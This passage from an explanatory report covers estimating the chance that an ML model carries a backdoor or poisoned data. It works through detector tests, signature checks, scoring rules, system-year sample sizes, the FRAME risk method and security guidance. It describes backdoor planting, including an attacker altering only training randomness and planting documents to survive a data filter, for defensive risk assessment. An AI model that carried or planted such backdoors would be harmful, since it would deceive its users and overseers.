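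Removal affects the estimate differently from a test because it changes the model instead of providing information about it. If removal disabled 90% of the backdoors that pass the 60% test, the remaining chance would fall from 0.85% to about 0.09%. That figure would be too low if backdoors that are hard to detect are also hard to remove.

### Repeated tests and other evidence

If a model passes two tests, Bayes' rule can be applied twice, with the posterior from one test as the prior for the next, but only if the tests' errors are independent both among backdoored models and among clean ones. Tests that look for similar signs tend to miss the same backdoors, like the file checks that fail together.

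In the table, each test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the prior is 2%. The middle column assumes that 30% of backdoors are invisible to every test of this type, and that each test independently catches six in seven of the remaining backdoors. It also assumes that all the tests flag the same clean models. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Clean results | Independent errors | 30% of backdoors invisible to all tests | Same errors every time |
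|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 2 | 0.36% | 0.67% | 0.85% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.64% | 0.85% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 0.64% | 0.85% |

TrojAI provides some evidence on how similar real detectors are. Reese and colleagues compared the scores that different detectors gave the same models, and found average correlations of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round. Some of this agreement is harmless, because accurate detectors agree whenever they are both right. Two detectors that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would have a correlation of 0.64 on an equal mix of clean and backdoored models. Combining detectors didn't reliably help, which is more worrying. In several of the nine rounds they analysed, the combinations did worse on unseen models than the best single detector, partly because they overfitted their training data. A separate analysis found that combining detectors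 from different teams worked better than combining one team's own.

False alarms can also share a cause. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors can mistake for backdoors. A second alarm from a similar test may therefore come from the same harmless shortcut.

Checks of signatures and provenance records also have error rates. A signature check misses anything done before signing, and it can reject an untampered file because of a damaged download or a lost key. Even a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data isn't conclusive. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the attacker they describe changes only the random numbers, so the customer would have to supply those or verify where they came from.

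Suppose a signature check catches 40% of backdoored models and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. On its own, a valid signature lowers a 2% prior to 1.2%, a smaller reduction than the 60% test gives. But the signature check can catch a swapped file whatever kind of backdoor it contains, while the scan can catch some kinds of backdoor no matter when the attacker planted them. If their errors are independent for that reason, a model that passes both has a 0.52% chance of containing a backdoor. That is lower than the 0.67% chance that remains after two similar scans (middle column), even though the signature check catches fewer backdoors than a second scan would.

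## How can the estimates be checked, and what decisions can they support?

The 0.52% chance of a backdoor after a clean scan and a valid signature depends on an illustrative 2% prior. A single outcome can't show whether such an estimate is accurate, because a compromise can occur even when a 1% estimate is correct, and under almost any estimate most years would pass without a compromise. Checking the estimates requires many forecasts and their outcomes, and hardly any such records exist for compromises of AI systems.

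### Calibration and scoring rules

Forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, without being useful. Suppose an analyst gives each of 1,000 systems a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and attackers compromise 20 of them. The forecasts are well calibrated, but if all 20 were among the 100 systems with weak defences, they didn't help anyone decide where to spend money. Forecasts of 20% for those 100 systems and 0% for the rest would be just as well calibrated and much more useful.

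A scoring rule gives credit for both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a compromise and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better. The first analyst scores 0.0196 and the second 0.016. Analysts do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true chance is q and the analyst states p, the expected score is

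q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same whatever the analyst says, and the squared term is smallest when p = q.

The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events too lightly. If the true chance is 1%, stating 2% adds 0.0001 to the expected score, and stating 0.01% adds about the same, although it is a hundredth of the truth. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to what happened. With this score, the second error adds almost 12 times as much as the first, and an analyst who gives an attack zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. The logarithmic score is probably better for estimates of compromise, which can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

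### How many system-years?

One system observed for one year is a system-year. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a group of similar systems has an annual rate of 1% or 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of concluding that the rate is above 1% when it is exactly 1%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a rate of 2%. On a bell curve these requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, and the gap between the two rates has to cover both:

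0.02 − 0.01 = 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n)

Solving for n gives 793, or roughly 800 system-years. The insurer would then expect 8 compromises at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one. If it treated 13 or more compromises as a sign of the higher rate, it would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time at the lower rate and detect the higher rate about 81% of the time.

A company with one system would need 800 years to check the estimate. An insurer with 800 systems could check it in one year, but only if the compromises are independent. If attackers always compromised the systems in groups of ten, the insurer would need about ten years (8,000 system-years).

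A record with no compromises gives only an upper limit on the annual probability of compromise. If that probability is p, the chance of no compromises in n independent system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3 when p is small, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 30 system-years without a compromise, p could still plausibly be as high as 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 such system-years.

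All these figures assume that somebody finds every compromise. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Share of compromises discovered | System-years needed to tell 1% from 2% | Upper limit after 300 system-years with none discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 1% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 2% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 10% |

As with reports of tampered training runs, the insurer also has to know the share, and counts of discovered compromises alone can't reveal it.

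Companies often don't disclose the compromises they do discover. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues write that data on incidents and losses across an industry were until recently too sensitive to share. They propose cryptographic methods that let a group compute totals without revealing any member's figures. In a simple version, each company splits its incident count into random numbers that add up to that count, and sends one to each member. Each member publishes only the sum of the numbers it received, and these sums add up to the group's total. The total could include compromises that companies have kept private, but it would still omit any they haven't found.

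Parts of the chain are easier to check. EPSS produces hundreds of thousands of forecasts, which its developers can compare with the next month's sensor records. A company can also feed harmless marked documents into its own data filter and count how many survive. If 20 of 100 survive, the 95% range for the survival rate is about 13% to 29%. That range is too wide to predict the outcome in the earlier example, where an attacker plants 1,000 documents and needs 250 to survive, because success goes from almost impossible at a 20% survival rate to almost certain at 30%. If 200 of 1,000 survive, the range narrows to 18–23%, and the attacker's chance of success is below 5% if the filter treats each document separately.

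### FRAME and agreement with experts

Because so few outcomes are available, developers of risk models often ask specialists whether the results look right. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, did this for a method that ranks more than 70 attacks on a machine-learning system. They designed the method for owners who know their system well but not the research on attacks.

The owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how bad various outcomes would be, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model give wrong answers. Eighteen cover feasibility factors, the conditions that help or hinder the attacker, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data or its labels, how thoroughly the company checks the data, how often it retrains, and how much the attacker knows about the model. None of the eighteen concerns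 software dependencies. The last four cover the model, its task, its data and its field. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner of a model that scores product reviews would see a question about slipping false reviews into the training set.

FRAME converts the answers about feasibility and harm to numbers from 0 to 1. For each attack, it multiplies the relevant feasibility factors together, rescales the result, and then calculates

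likelihood = rescaled feasibility × success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

It calculates the likelihood of digital and physical attacks separately, then combines the two with the "at least one" formula. The published formula for impact subtracts each severity from one and multiplies the results, so worse outcomes would lower the score. This contradicts the paper's explanation, so the formula is probably missing a "one minus" at the front.

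FRAME's attack success rates come from research papers published since 2010. ChatGPT-4o extracted the rates, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. If the dataset has an exact match for the attack and the system, FRAME uses only that match. Otherwise, it loosens the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. The rates may be too high for many real systems because more than half of the papers concern computer vision and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail.

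The rescaling takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and stretches the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Suppose feasibility ranges from 0.001 to 0.4 across all attacks, and poisoning has a feasibility of 0.1, a success rate of 80% and an impact of 0.9. Its rescaled feasibility is 0.77 and its risk score is 5.5. If the company then blocks every attack easier than poisoning, the rescaled feasibility of poisoning becomes 1 and its score rises to 7.2, although poisoning is no easier than before. The score can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but it isn't a probability and can't be compared between systems. It also doesn't account for whether anyone attempts the attack.

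Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. People who worked on each system answered the questions and then agreed that FRAME had identified the most serious risks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also studied the results, discussed them and filled in one questionnaire together.

| System | Specialists' rating for overall accuracy | Highest-ranked poisoning attack |
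|---|---|---|
| Scoring product reviews | 9 out of 10 | None in the top five |
| Detecting malicious email | 9 out of 10 | None in the top five |
| Steering mobile network traffic | 10 out of 10 | First, with a score of 7.0 |
| Ranking product images | 8 out of 10 | Third, with 4.7 |
| Directing satellite beams | 10 out of 10 | Second, with 6.4 |
| Judging product relevance | 8 out of 10 | Third, with 3.7 |

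These ratings show that specialists find the rankings sensible, which is useful to an owner who couldn't have produced one, but they are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The specialists saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. They also know much of the same literature that FRAME draws on, so they may share its mistakes. The test was also hard for FRAME to fail. For the product-relevance system, the specialists rated one of the top five attacks only 2 out of 10 for relevance, and the paper treats this as agreement because FRAME had given that attack a low score.

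A stricter test would have the specialists rank the attacks before seeing the results, or rate a shuffled list alongside the real one. The shuffled list would work like the false probabilities that Murray and colleagues planted for a reviewer to find. Even then, the test would measure agreement about which attacks are serious, not how often they happen.

FRAME can also recalculate the scores after a company adds a defence. For the review scorer, the paper considers training the model on hostile inputs, after which the top attack succeeds 30% of the time. The paper multiplies the old score by 0.3, lowering it from 5.98 to 1.80. But the old score already includes a success rate. If that rate was 80%, the old score should be multiplied by 0.3/0.8, which gives 2.2, so the paper's method exaggerates the benefit.

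### The case against quantified security

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) reviewed much of the research on measuring security from 1981 to 2008, and classified it by what it measured, what it assumed and how it had been validated. It found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because researchers had done too little to test them against real data. It also found that many assumptions came from other fields, with little evidence that they hold for systems in use. Much of this still applies. The beta-factor model comes from the study of equipment failures, LEV has no known margin of error, and Leytes trained and tested a method for finding dangerous vendors on data from the same simulator.

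Herley (2016) makes a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, which is that although an attack can show that a system is insecure, no observation can show that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. For the same reason, nobody can refute a prediction of harm unless it has a deadline. Herley used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't disprove a warning that somebody will eventually guess it. New attacks can therefore always justify adding a protection, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary.

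This suggests that risk estimates may drift upwards, because a successful attack will expose an analyst's mistake in assuming that attackers can't do something, but nothing will expose the opposite mistake. But Herley's argument is also a reason to state a probability and a period, because data can contradict a claim of 1% a year across a group of systems, although this may take 800 system-years of observation.

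Defenders of measurement accept that the numbers are imperfect. A reply to Verendel on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, argues that the hypothesis he criticizes is too broad. Nobody can represent health "correctly" in numbers either, but doctors measure many aspects of it usefully. *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) answers the objection that security experiments are untenable by pointing to structured observation of the world.

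Woods and Böhme (2021) report in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* that, in simple statistics, companies that spend more on security or install updates appear to suffer more compromises. This can happen even when updates work, if the companies that attract attackers are also more likely to update quickly. Suppose quick updates halve the annual risk, from 10% to 5% for companies that attract attackers and from 1% to 0.5% for the same number of companies that don't. If 80% of the first group update quickly but only 20% of the second do, the overall rate is 4.1% for quick updaters and 2.8% for slow ones. Woods and Böhme find that once researchers account for threat and exposure, measures of security help to explain rates of compromise, especially when a study uses several of them. This partly answers Verendel, though it supports comparisons between companies more than precise forecasts for a single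 company.

A decision about security spending implies a judgement about probability, even if nobody states a number. A company that declines to spend $50,000 a year on a measure that would certainly prevent a $5 million loss is acting as if the annual chance of that loss were below 1%. If the company writes that estimate down, colleagues can challenge it and correct it as they get more evidence. However, people may trust the number more than they should, so it's important to know how accurate it must be for each decision.

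### Decisions that need only a ranking

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different plausible inputs to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the owner of the example system can afford only one of four measures. More careful updates would halve the risk from every package, and better filtering would halve the risk from the data. Signing model files would remove 40% of the training risk, as in the earlier example, and requiring a second person's approval would remove 70%. The last four columns show how many percentage points each measure takes off the total. All the inputs are illustrative.

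| Each package | Data | Training | Total | Updates | Filtering | Signing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 20.6% | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 7.8% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 27.8% | 7.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 13.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Approval ranks above signing in every row because both reduce the same risk, approval by 70% and signing by 40%. The owner can therefore choose between them without knowing whether the training risk is 0.1% or 10%. The choice between routes is much less certain because updates, filtering and approval each rank first in at least one row.

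A break-even value can let the owner choose between measures without a precise risk estimate. If the training risk is 10%, careful updates help more than approval only if each package has an annual chance of compromise above about 0.075%, so the owner only needs to judge whether the package risk is above or below that value. Since 0.1% may well be too high for a typical package, approval could easily be the better choice at that training risk.

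An error that affects every input equally has little effect on a ranking. If all the probabilities in the first row are ten times too high, the true total is 2.3% instead of 20.6%, but the order of the four measures stays the same. An attacker who switches routes could change the order, so the owner should repeat the calculation for that kind of attacker.

### Decisions that need an accurate number

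Whether a measure is worth its price depends on the actual probabilities. If a compromise would cost $1 million, careful updates save an average of about $84,000 a year in the first row and $9,600 in the second. Every row would justify buying them for $5,000, and no row would justify $200,000. At $30,000, whether they are worth buying depends on the package risk, which the owner doesn't know.

Certifying that a risk is below a fixed limit is harder still. If a customer demands an annual chance of compromise below 5%, the example system just passes in the second row and fails in the other four. The owner can't tell from its own experience which row is right. Even if it detected every compromise, it would need about 60 system-years with no detected compromise to bring the 95% upper limit down to 5%. If it detected only a tenth of them, it would need about 600. An insurer setting a premium faces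 the same difficulty, as does a buyer comparing suppliers whose analysts used different assumptions.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

Guidance can avoid this difficulty by recommending good practices instead of requiring probabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025, distinct from the later joint guidance of the same title from New Zealand's NCSC) gives a key question for each risk. The question for data poisoning is how an organisation ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data, and the question for stored models is how it verifies that a saved file is not compromised. Neither question requires a numerical probability.

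The recommended measures include identifying every supplier, getting data and models from trusted sources, checking signatures, using file formats that can't run code, and keeping a software bill of materials. The guidance also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any whose outputs differ greatly from the rest. It warns that although more security tools are becoming available, their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

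The guidance cites 2025 research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning, and a separate survey in which 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. The 25% isn't usable as a base rate for the annual chance of a working backdoor, so it doesn't show that the example system's 2% for data is far too low. The guidance gives no period for the figure and doesn't say what counted as a victim. Some organisations may have included poisoned data that had no effect, and others can't have reported poisoning they never noticed.

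The German Marshall Fund's *Quantifying Risk* argues that NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework put risk at the centre of how organisations discuss security but gave them no tools to measure it. For known software flaws, industry now has such a tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Some official rules, such as the 72-hour deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, depend instead on observed events, so nobody has to agree on a probability before applying them.

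Contracts could help supply the missing data. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends including security requirements in contracts, and these could give the buyer a right to audit the supplier. The buyer could use that right to ask how many training runs the supplier has completed, how many cases of tampering it found and how it looked for them.
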